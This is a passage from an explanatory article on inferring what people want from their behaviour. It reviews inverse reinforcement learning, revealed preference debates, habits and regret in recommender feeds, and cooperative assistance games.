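The left side is the most reward the person could lose under the assistant's policy π, across every reward function R they might have. The right side is half the most they could lose under any policy. Suppose cake and salad can each be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst mistake is to serve a dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1, for a regret of 2. An assistant that always serves cake risks this. If it tosses a coin instead, the person in that case gets 0 on average when they could have had 1, so the regret is at most 1. The bound is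 half of 2, so no policy can guarantee a regret below 1.

This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, and it gives no reason to think that cake haters are common. It shows only that our confidence in serving the cake can't come from the behaviour alone.

### Why the simplest explanation may not be the true one

Armstrong and Mindermann spend most of their paper arguing that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, doesn't pick out the true explanation here. Scientists use this preference to choose among the countless theories that fit their data, so it seems like an obvious reason to reject the cake hater as a ridiculous explanation.

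They measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, so the planner and reward function together can't be much shorter than the policy itself. Each of the three explanations for the cake is the policy with a line or two added, so all three are about as short as an explanation can be. For the cake lover, the added lines give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. For the person with no preference, they make the planner output the policy.

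The cake lover example looks harmless because it is so small. Applied to a whole life, the same method gives a reward of 1 to everything the person does, including dropping the cake on the floor, so it implies that nobody ever makes a mistake. The true explanation has to include the mistakes, which makes it longer. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers, which are obviously irrelevant, influence how much they will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of someone's wants would have to specify how much such things sway them in every situation.

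Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this information isn't in the policy. They point out that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, that people disagree about which choice is rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some change their minds when they hear an argument. This part of their case is a conjecture. Someone could reply that the shortest way to write down a complicated person's behaviour is to describe the wants and the thinking that produced it. The true pair of wants and thinking would then be about as short as the others.

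Even then, a different pair of planner and rewards would fit the behaviour equally well. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true pair and have the planner treat each reward as its opposite, the behaviour stays the same but the wants are the exact reverse of the truth. The program for this pair is only slightly longer.

How much "slightly" matters depends on the programming language. A standard way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit reversal would make the cake hater about a thousand times less likely than the cake lover. But in a language whose basic operation is to pick the lowest number, the cake lover would need the extra bits. We could also invent a language in which the true pair is the single character "0". Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, meaning ones that can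 express simple operations like reversing a sign in short programs. Nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. Choosing a language because it makes the right answer short also requires knowing something about the right answer that the person's behaviour doesn't reveal.

Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because simulating the person with no preference takes no longer than simulating the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would rule out the three simple pairs, but probably not other pairs that split the complexity more evenly.

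### Assumptions that have to come from somewhere else

People nevertheless judge each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. They call these beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour normative assumptions. The toddlers who handed back the marker assumed that people reach for what they want. Noisy rationality is also a normative assumption, and a strong one, because it treats every departure from the best action as a random slip. Researchers hope to find a few weaker assumptions that let the observer learn the rest from data.

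Looking inside a person's head would tell us things that their behaviour does not. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, has a very strong hand, and calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want the opposite, to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand must be even better. If we could read her reasoning as a program, we would see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when those chances are good or bad. But this works only if we know that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and in a brain somebody has to supply those labels.

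Wrong assumptions become more dangerous once the assistant can influence the person. Suppose an advertiser shows people a manipulative advert, they buy the product, and the advertiser's system infers that they really like it. Their behaviour also fits the explanation that the advert overrode what they wanted. An assistant that gives even a small probability to the first explanation may push people towards wants that are easy to satisfy, if the expected reward is high enough.

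### When the behavioural model is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an assistant with a sensible, nearly correct model of a person's behaviour will not necessarily reach nearly correct conclusions about what that person wants.

Suppose the woman in the bakery example counts a reward one step later at 90% of its value, so that the detour is worth 4 to her and going straight home is worth 3. If the assistant assumes a rate of 95%, it could explain her walk with a reward of −91 for going to the bakery and 100 for going home from there, because −91 + 0.95 × 100 = 4. But at her real rate of 90%, those rewards make the detour worth −1, which implies that she should avoid a bakery she chooses to visit every day. A smaller error in the rate would have the same effect if the rewards were larger.

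Skalse and Abate measure such errors by a distance between reward functions, which is 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. A reward function that is zero everywhere contains no information about what anyone wants, and its distance from any real preference is 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, the assistant can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, so in the worst case it does no better than if it had learned nothing. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so the assumed rate will almost always be a little wrong.

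The same holds for errors about how the world works. Someone who steps to the right on ice might be equally likely to land straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One person might value all three landings at 1, while another values landing straight to the right at −1 and each of the others at 2. The average is 1 for both, so they behave identically on ice. On dry ground, where every step goes where they intend, the first would step right and the second would not. An assistant that hasn't noticed the ice can't tell which person it is watching.

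Small errors in observing behaviour can also lead to large errors about what a person wants. If someone chooses tea over coffee 51% of the time, a slight miscount would suggest that they prefer coffee. This may not matter much if they are nearly indifferent, but the same percentages would also fit someone who cares a great deal and chooses badly.

By contrast, a wrong value for β, the reliability parameter in noisy rationality, does no harm in these proofs because it only rescales the rewards. The proofs assume that the assistant knows the whole policy. The choice of β mattered so much in the kettle example because the assistant had seen only a few actions and was choosing from a fixed list of goals.

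Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis covers the worst case, where one contrived reward function can invalidate the guarantee. Rewards of −91 and 100 for a walk home are contrived, and an assistant that preferred smaller numbers would never consider them. In practice, the damage may be more in proportion to the error in the behavioural model. They also cite a study by Chan and colleagues, who simulated several known human biases and found that a wrong behavioural model can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but that these errors shrink as the model improves.

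Another way to avoid a wrong assumption is to assume less. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only an upper limit on how much reward each person's behaviour loses compared with the best possible, instead of modelling how people make mistakes. They keep every reward function consistent with that limit. Suppose the values of cake and salad can't be negative and add up to 1. If someone who always takes cake loses at most 0.1 by doing so, cake must be worth at least 0.45 to them. This rules out that they hate cake, but not that they are indifferent, with each worth 0.5, or even slightly prefer salad.

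In Kim and colleagues' work, adding people who share the same reward function can only shrink the set of possible reward functions or leave it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if a new person does things the others didn't and has a strict enough limit. With a single person, an assistant might treat their rested and tired days separately and set a looser limit for the tired ones. But someone has to specify the limits, because they can't be inferred from the behaviour, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function.

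### A measurement with simulated characters

Worst-case proofs don't show how much an observer can usually infer about someone's wants. Nobody can measure this directly in people, because nobody has a list of their true wants to check against. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) therefore used invented characters. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, play 36 characters exploring a dungeon on a grid. Each character combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine value systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which range from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". Starace and Soule then trained other programs to identify the character from about 1.2 million recorded steps.

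The programs identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time. They identified the value system, which the paper calls a belief system, at most 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A character that wants wealth keeps picking up treasure, but one that helps a stranger may do so out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep things in balance. The programs recognised chaotic evil characters most often, at 59%, because few other characters rob and betray people. They recognised lawful neutral ones only 23% of the time.

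More revealing situations helped only a little. Starace and Soule raised the share of squares that tested a character's values from 30% to 81% and also gave the programs the questions characters asked about their surroundings. One of the weaker programs improved from 19% to 23%.

These figures come from one small language model playing roles, not from humans, and rely on one set of moral categories borrowed from a game. The acting wasn't always convincing. In one example the paper gives of good role-play, a chaotic evil character who is offered the chance to abuse prisoners reports the abuse to the authorities. When three other language models played the characters, the same programs, without retraining, identified motivations only 59% to 64% of the time and value systems 11% to 22% of the time. The 34% may also partly reflect the programs' weakness, since a better one might find patterns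 they missed.

The near-perfect score for motivations doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the programs learned from thousands of games labelled with the right answer, and those labels add information beyond the characters' behaviour. An assistant that has just met someone has no such labels for that person.

### What human writing adds

The nearest substitute is human writing, which is full of people explaining why they did things, including things they didn't want to do. A language model trained on it can start from the expectation that people who take cake usually like cake, that some take it to be polite, and that almost nobody eats it because they hate it. Starace and Soule note that programs have sorted people into 16 personality types from their social media posts with 74% to 83% accuracy, and attribute this to the explanations in the posts.

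Skalse and Abate show how such knowledge could help in principle. Suppose it narrows the possible reward functions to a set that has a 95% chance of containing the true one. If the behavioural model's errors do little damage within that set, the assistant will end up close to the true reward function with at least 95% probability. But it is hard to draw up a set that leaves out the contrived reward functions and keeps the true one.

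An assistant trained on human text learns what people typically want from outside the person's own behaviour, but writing is also behaviour. If everyone were perfectly irrational, they would write that they loved what they hated. Training on human text therefore relies on a normative assumption too, that people mostly mean what they write. This is much safer than assuming that one person never makes a mistake. Knowing what is typical helps least with people whose reasons are unusual. If someone dislikes cake but always takes it to please the host, an assistant that relies on what is typical will keep bringing them more.

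## What choices leave out: beliefs, unseen options, habits and regret

A guest who dislikes cake may still take it because they want to please the host. Economists have argued for decades about what an observer may conclude from choices like this. In older theories, people have preferences and their choices follow from them. Revealed preference theory, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains, starts from the choices and treats a preference as a formal description of them. On this view, someone who always takes cake over salad prefers cake by definition.

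Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, has long criticised this approach, beginning with *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). In his 1977 essay *Rational fools*, he calls it "definitional egoism", because it counts people as pursuing their own interest whatever they do, so long as their choices are consistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he argues that choices alone can't even show whether someone is consistent. For example, a guest may take a slice of cake when two are left but decline when only one is left. These choices look inconsistent until we learn that the guest thinks it rude to take the last slice.

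Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour can fit any set of wants, but this result is too general to show what an assistant needs to find out. In practice, an assistant most often misjudges what the person believed, which options they noticed, whether they acted out of habit, and whether they would stand by the choice afterwards.

### What the person believes

People's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their wants. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) gives the example of a woman who watches a series of coin flips and accepts a lower payout to bet that the next flip will differ from the recent ones. She might enjoy betting on change. Much more plausibly, she wants money and has fallen for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several heads a tail is "due". An assistant would find her more bets of this kind if it accepted the first explanation, but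 tell her the odds if it accepted the second. The second explanation assumes that she values money equally whichever way the coin lands, which her bets can't establish.

A person can also act on an incomplete picture of their surroundings, because people save effort by planning with a simplified one. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane because their picture leaves out the lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian understands bike lanes might conclude that the pedestrian wants to be hit by a bicycle. Rane and colleagues call this mismatch between the person's concepts and the observer's a failure of concept alignment.

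In their main example, Alice wants a coffee. She much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An assistant that assumes she knows the way concludes that she likes the restaurant better.

Rane and colleagues give an upper limit on how much reward the assistant could lose through this assumption:

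loss ≤ γ × R × d / (1 − γ)²

- R is the largest reward available in any situation.
- d measures how far the person's picture of where actions lead differs from the truth, at the point where it differs most.
- γ is the discount rate, as before.

At a discount rate of 0.9, the limit is 90 times R × d, and at 0.99 it is 9,900 times. The same gap in Alice's knowledge can therefore do far more damage if she cares about the distant future. The limit describes the worst case, as Skalse and Abate's results do.

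To find out whether people allow for such gaps, Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants replays of characters walking through small mazes towards a pink goal or a yellow one. The mazes contained blocks with pale squares that the characters could walk through but might overlook. In the hardest case, the character preferred pink but hadn't noticed the pale squares, so it reached pink in only one of three mazes. In that case, 70% of participants correctly judged that the character preferred pink. In the three easier cases, 98% or 99% were right. A standard IRL program gave the wrong answer in the hardest case, with high confidence.

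The experiment made the task easier than it is in real life by telling participants that people might miss the squares and would always head for their favourite goal if they thought they could reach it. Even so, nearly a third of participants took the character's visits to yellow as a sign that the character preferred yellow.

### What the person believes about the assistant

People's instructions depend partly on what they think the assistant can do. Someone who doesn't realise their assistant can book tables may ask only for the restaurant's phone number. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) study the opposite error, in which a person asks for something the assistant can't do.

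Their example is a household robot that has to make tea. Left to itself, it would use the nearest leaves, the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. The person has explained what to do: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take down the good leaves and make the tea. But the robot can't climb ladders.

The robot can still learn from the plan by working out what the person expected it to achieve. It simulates the plan using a model of what the person believes about the robot, including that it can climb. At the end of the simulation, there is tea, the leaves are good, the ladder is by the cupboard and the robot has used it. The person's real goal must be among these facts, but it needn't include all of them.

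To judge which facts matter, the robot applies the reasoning behind inverse planning: a person who would accept any tea has no reason to send a robot up a ladder. Each fact gets a probability proportional to exp(−β × gap), where the gap is the difference in length between the person's plan and the shortest plan the person believes would make tea and bring about that fact. A wish for good leaves explains the long plan well, but so does a wish to have the robot use the ladder, so the robot has to ask about the ladder. It asks about particular facts because "Is tea all you want?" would get a poor answer. People don't think to mention what they can't imagine being otherwise, such as that tea contains water.

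Mechergui and Sreedharan tried the method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the robot needed no questions because it could find another way to bring about everything the person expected. The reduction in questions varied across the other 12. One problem with 55 facts to check took about 29 questions on average, while one with 7 took more than 6.

The people in the study were simulated. The researchers created each one's false beliefs by randomly deleting conditions from the robot's own model, then told the robot exactly what those beliefs were. A real assistant would have to infer those beliefs, and people's misconceptions about AI systems are unlikely to be random.

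### Options the person never considered

A choice is evidence of a preference only over the alternatives the person had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack that contains more. She notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

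The formula from the kettle example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the robot starts out thinking that the shopper is equally likely to be one of two kinds. One kind values the flashy pack at 2 and the plain pack at 0, and the other values them the reverse. With β = 1, the first kind would buy the flashy pack 88% of the time and the second kind 12%, so when the robot sees her buy it, it becomes 88% sure that she likes the packaging. But if she saw only the flashy pack, both kinds of shopper would have bought it, and the robot should still be at 50%.

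Freedman and colleagues simulated people choosing routes across grids that contained lava and a goal, and a robot with a wrong list of the routes available to them. In the typical case, the error did no harm, because the robot's conclusions were still good enough for it to pick the route it would have picked with the right list. The researchers also proved that if the person's best route is one that they really had and the robot knows about, the effects of listing too many alternatives and listing too few cancel out on average, provided that both errors are equally likely.

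The largest losses, about ten times those in the milder cases, occurred when the robot wrongly believed the best route was available to the person and also overlooked some of the routes the person did have. Someone who takes the night bus during a rail strike has chosen the best option available. But an assistant that doesn't know about the strike could mistake the bus for the worst option, and may conclude that the person likes slow journeys.

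When a person chooses something the assistant thought was impossible, the assistant can easily tell that its list of options is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that it should then fall back on some safe behaviour. But it can't learn from anything the shopper does at the till that she never saw the plain pack.

### Habits

Sometimes a person knows all the options and the facts but doesn't consider them when choosing. Psychologists distinguish planning from habit, in which people repeat what has worked before. Habits take little effort but adjust slowly when circumstances change.

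*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but those with extensive training continued. An observer who saw only the pressing would have concluded that the extensively trained rats still wanted the food.

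Gershman and colleagues tested whether people consider habit when predicting others' behaviour. They showed 264 adults a map on which someone travelled from work to home by the shortest route, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. After two trips, 94% of participants expected the traveller to take the shortcut, and after eight trips 86% did. Both groups probably overestimated how likely the traveller was to take it. The researchers cite studies of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts.

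In a follow-up that mentioned habit, participants thought the traveller was more likely to stick to the old route as the number of days rose, though the figure levelled off at around 50%. When the researchers removed the word "habit" from the instructions, the number of days made no significant difference. That version had only 33 participants, so it could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that people, like IRL programs, tend to treat behaviour as planned unless prompted otherwise.

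Small everyday actions seem to provide such a prompt. In another experiment, participants read about a man starting a new job who is warned that his office door jams if he turns the knob anticlockwise. They predicted which way he would turn it, from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise, but 41 if they turned anticlockwise, despite the warning. Other participants were told that he had turned the knob anticlockwise, as he did at home, and trapped a colleague inside. Of these 41 participants, 32 attributed his action to habit and only one thought he had meant to do it.

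Haste mattered too. Participants gave an average of 33 when they read that the man with anticlockwise knobs at home was late for a meeting, and 64 when they read that he hesitated first. An assistant could use the same cues and give less weight to what a person does in a rush or has done the same way for years.

Habit changes how an assistant should count evidence. In the kettle example, each repeated choice counted as new evidence of what the person wanted. But if the person reaches for the kettle out of habit, the hundredth time adds almost no evidence beyond the tenth, and the habit may reflect what they wanted when they moved in rather than what they want now.

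### Choices people regret

When a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps, the host may not know whether to refill it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will move the bowl. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) give this example in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* and apply it to social media, where people often spend hours that they later regret.

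Their model divides a user into two selves. An impulsive self reacts only to the current post and, if it appeals, goes on to the next. A reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to leave whenever the impulsive self lets go. On average:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
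- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.
- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

The first part of each formula covers the time when the user is glad to be there. The second part covers the time after the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. Here are some results with v = 2 and W = 1:

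| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Posts that hold the user's interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish posts | 0.9 | 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| Even more moreish posts | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only the number of posts viewed can't tell the second feed from the third. Both nearly double that number, but the second feed doubles the value to the user, while the third destroys most of it. If the company takes the third feed as a success and goes further in the same direction, its most active users suddenly quit.

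The company in this model wants to make its users happy but misreads them. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser add-on working solely for the user would have the same problem if it learned only from the user's activity. A personal assistant that learned this way would have it too.

Their model treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. This is a normative assumption, and it can be wrong. Someone may sincerely plan to spend every evening reading serious novels, watch comedies instead, and be happier for it. An endorsed preference is one the person would stand by on reflection, which is not always the one that sounds more respectable.

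Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, measured the gap between what people click on and what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to reply, share, linger or otherwise engage. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which were which, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

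The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| How much users wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

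Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users said it was barely better than showing them the latest tweets, and worse for political tweets. Engagement is therefore a poor guide to what people want from political posts, but since users slightly preferred the algorithm overall, these results don't justify ignoring engagement altogether.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This feed does well by the standard of direct alignment, regardless of its effect on public debate. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user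 to choose from, half picked by the algorithm, so a feed drawn from more tweets might turn out differently.

In a more recent experiment that changed what people saw, researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a third feed that ranked toxic posts and the most prolific posters lower (Northwestern University, 2026). Over two months and roughly 20 million posts, the third feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable, so people evidently didn't miss much of what they had been engaging with.

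### Wants that are still forming

Both selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model know what they like, but people are often still finding out. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. An assistant that treats the early choices as informed will recommend romances to a person who was only trying them out.

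What the assistant can learn depends on how the person learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the person's average loss per choice, compared with the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The assistant can then do well by simply assuming that the person's most recent choice is their favourite. Over the whole period, its recommendations lose little more than the person's own choices did.

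But the researchers prove that under this assumption no method can reliably work out how much the person prefers thrillers to everything else. Someone who slightly prefers thrillers and someone who can't stand anything else may both watch thrillers nearly every night. The assistant will need to know how strong the preference is when the only thriller available costs £5 more than a comedy.

The second, more demanding model assumes that the person chooses by noisy rationality, using estimates of their own tastes that become accurate over time. If the assistant knows the value of β, it can infer how strong the person's preferences are from how often they pick each genre, because someone who only slightly prefers thrillers will keep watching other things too.

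All of these results assume that the person's tastes are fixed. But an assistant that recommends films or music also shapes what its user likes. If it plays jazz every morning to someone who would have rated jazz 2 out of 10, and a year later they rate it 8, the assistant has done well by their new tastes and badly by their old ones. Observing the person more closely won't settle which rating should count, and an assistant that always uses the latest rating would count manipulation as success, as the advertiser's system did.

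This influence also complicates the evidence. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithm with tweets from accounts users had chosen to follow, but they acknowledge that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them. The algorithm therefore partly shaped the measure of what users wanted, which was supposed to be independent of it.

### The case for looking only at choices

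*The Case for Mindless Economics* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2005) is the best-known defence of the view that economists need no evidence except choices. They argue that economic models exist to explain what people choose. Data on choices can decide between models that predict different choices, and when two models predict the same choices, an economist has no reason to care which one describes what goes on in people's heads.

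Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this kind of view behaviourism, because it treats preferences and beliefs as convenient descriptions of how people tend to behave. The opposing view, mentalism, holds that preferences and beliefs are real things we can't see, like electrons. Dietrich and List observe that behaviourism went out of fashion in psychology and linguistics long ago but remains the orthodoxy in economics.

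Inferring preferences from choices has a good record at prediction, and has sometimes been useful for more than that. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers applied IRL to 110 million trips on Google Maps and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. In Denmark, which taxes new cars heavily, economists inferred people's preferences from the cars they owned and traded. They calculated that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

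Helping one person is harder than predicting her choices, because two explanations that predict the same choices can call for different help. The woman betting on coin flips will place the same bet tomorrow whether she enjoys change or misunderstands chance. A bookmaker can ignore the difference, but an assistant trying to help her should take it into account.

A behaviourist could answer that the two explanations predict different choices in some situation. If the person betting stops once she is told the odds, she was mistaken. Similarly, someone could tell Alice that the building is unlocked and see where she buys her next coffee. This is a good answer, and an assistant can often run such tests. But the assistant first has to suspect that Alice doesn't know about the building, so it needs a theory of her beliefs to choose the test.

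The answer also fails for regretted choices. The guest at the party already knows the facts about crisps. He eats them when the bowl is in front of him, but he would ask the host to move it if he could do so without embarrassment. These two choices conflict. An economist can predict each one in its own setting, but the host has to decide which to respect.

Some preferences never lead to a choice. *Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008) gives as examples preferring one season to another and what someone would do as emperor of Rome. Schipper (2009) argues that even standard economics has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal, and that economists already make meaningful use of other evidence. If so, Gul and Pesendorfer's restriction is too strict for economics as well as for assistants.

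### Estimating beliefs and wants together

The obvious remedy is to infer what the person believes at the same time as what they want:

P(wants, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(actions | wants, beliefs) × P(wants, beliefs)

Baker and colleagues did this for the student looking for a food truck, and Rane and colleagues for Alice. Suppose an assistant starts by thinking it equally likely that Alice prefers the bakery or the fast-food restaurant, and equally likely that she does or doesn't know about the unlocked building. She goes to the fast-food restaurant. If we ignore random slips, this rules out only one of the four combinations, the one where she prefers the bakery and knows how to reach it. The chance that she prefers the bakery falls from one in two to one in three, whereas an assistant that assumed she knew about the building would put it at zero.

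A hundred more visits to the same restaurant would leave the figure at one in three, because both remaining explanations predict them equally well. Progress requires a different kind of observation. If Alice passes other branches of the restaurant and the bakery on a street where both are in plain view and chooses the bakery, the assistant can conclude that she prefers it and that she hadn't known about the building.

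The mazes worked in the same way. One of the three let the character reach the pink goal without using the pale squares, which was enough for the joint method to get the hard case right. Across the four cases, its conclusions had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants', compared with 0.76 for the method that inferred only wants. Four cases are too few to rely much on the exact figures.

Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, explains that economists need additional data because ordinary records of choices mix up what people want with what they perceive. To separate the two, an assistant needs some choices where it knows what the person could see, or an independent record of what they looked at. Experimenters can do the reverse by offering money, so they already know what people want and can attribute any mistakes to attention.

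Detecting regret requires evidence from outside the moment of choice. Ratings are one source, but Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely get them. Another is whether people come back. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits provide information about value that visit length doesn't. Milli and colleagues mention a recommendation system that other researchers designed on this principle. This evidence would also be weaker if people opened the app out of habit.

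Nobody has shown that joint inference works outside small, artificial settings. Rane and colleagues specified in advance that the character might overlook the pale squares, so their program had only one yes-or-no question about beliefs to answer. Twenty such questions would have more than a million possible combinations of answers, most of them irrelevant to where Alice buys coffee. The assistant could ask her whether she knows about the way through the building, but only if it has considered that she might not.

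## Actions that are meant to be read

When Alice went to the fast-food restaurant, she was only buying coffee. If she had known an assistant was watching and would fetch her coffee from then on, she might have stopped by the courtyard first and pointed at the bakery. The methods described so far mostly assume that people act as if nobody were learning from them. But people who know an assistant is learning may choose an action partly for what the assistant will learn from it.

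Researchers call this behaviour pedagogic. A pragmatic assistant expects it and infers why the person chose one action over another, while a literal assistant interprets every action as if the person were alone.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the situation as a game with two players, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the assistant both act, and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. They try to choose policies that make this total as large as possible on average:

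total = Σ γᵗ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), added up over every step t

- s is the situation at that step, aᴴ is the person's action and aᴿ is the assistant's.
- θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows it from the start, while the assistant knows only how likely each possible θ is.
- R is the reward that both players receive.
- γ is the discount rate, as before.

The assistant doesn't take on the person's wants as its own. A robot that sees a person make coffee every morning and infers that the person wants coffee should bring them a cup, not start wanting coffee itself. The definition also doesn't require the person to teach or the assistant to learn. They do so when it helps, because both get a better result when the assistant knows more about what the person wants.

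IRL is the special case in which the person acts as if the assistant didn't exist. The assistant then does best by using IRL to infer how likely each value of θ is and acting optimally for the average θ. But when the assistant uses IRL, the person can often do better than acting as if alone.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a two-move game. The person first makes either two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The assistant then makes either 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. At the start, the assistant treats every value of θ as equally likely.

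A person acting as if alone makes two staples if they prefer staples even slightly, because two staples are worth 2(1 − θ) and one staple plus one paperclip is worth 1. An assistant using IRL therefore infers from two staples that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the assistant makes 90 staples. If the person makes two paperclips, it similarly makes 90 paperclips. If the person makes one of each, it concludes that they value the two equally, so it makes 50 of each.

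The table shows what each opening move leads to in total, counting what both players make.

| θ | Two staples, then 90 staples | One of each, then 50 of each | Two paperclips, then 90 paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.6 | 51 | 18.4 |
| 0.4 | 55.2 | 51 | 36.8 |
| 0.45 | 50.6 | 51 | 41.4 |
| 0.49 | 46.9 | 51 | 45.1 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 51 | 46 |

At θ = 0.49, the person slightly prefers staples, and making two of them would be worth 0.02 more than making one of each. But the assistant would then make 90 staples, when 50 of each would be better. If the person makes one of each instead, the assistant makes 50 of each, and the person gains about 4 overall.

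Making one of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is. Making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), which is larger than 51 only when θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Similarly, making two paperclips is better only when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Anyone whose θ is between these two values should make one of each.

The assistant has no reason to change its replies once the person behaves this way. One of each now covers a range of preferences, but their average is still 0.5, so 50 of each remains the best reply. Neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. The benefit is modest here, since only about one in nine values of θ falls in the range and the gain is never more than 5.

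The difference between acting to teach and simply acting well can be larger when there is more to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map on which some areas were better than others. In their example, an expert acting alone went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A person who considered what the robot would learn visited both good areas. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot did significantly better after demonstrations meant to teach it, even though it still used ordinary IRL.

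The robot also did best when it expected the person to be fairly reliable but not perfect. If it expected perfection, many different preferences would have produced the same route, so the person could not show which were theirs.

### Doing nothing as a signal

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) studies a cooking game for a person and an assistant, in which the person's clearest signal is sometimes to do nothing. The person wants either a sandwich, which takes two portions of bread and one of meat, or a soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes, but can't tell the assistant which. In each round, each player prepares one portion of an ingredient or nothing. They score 1 if they end up with the right dish and 0 otherwise.

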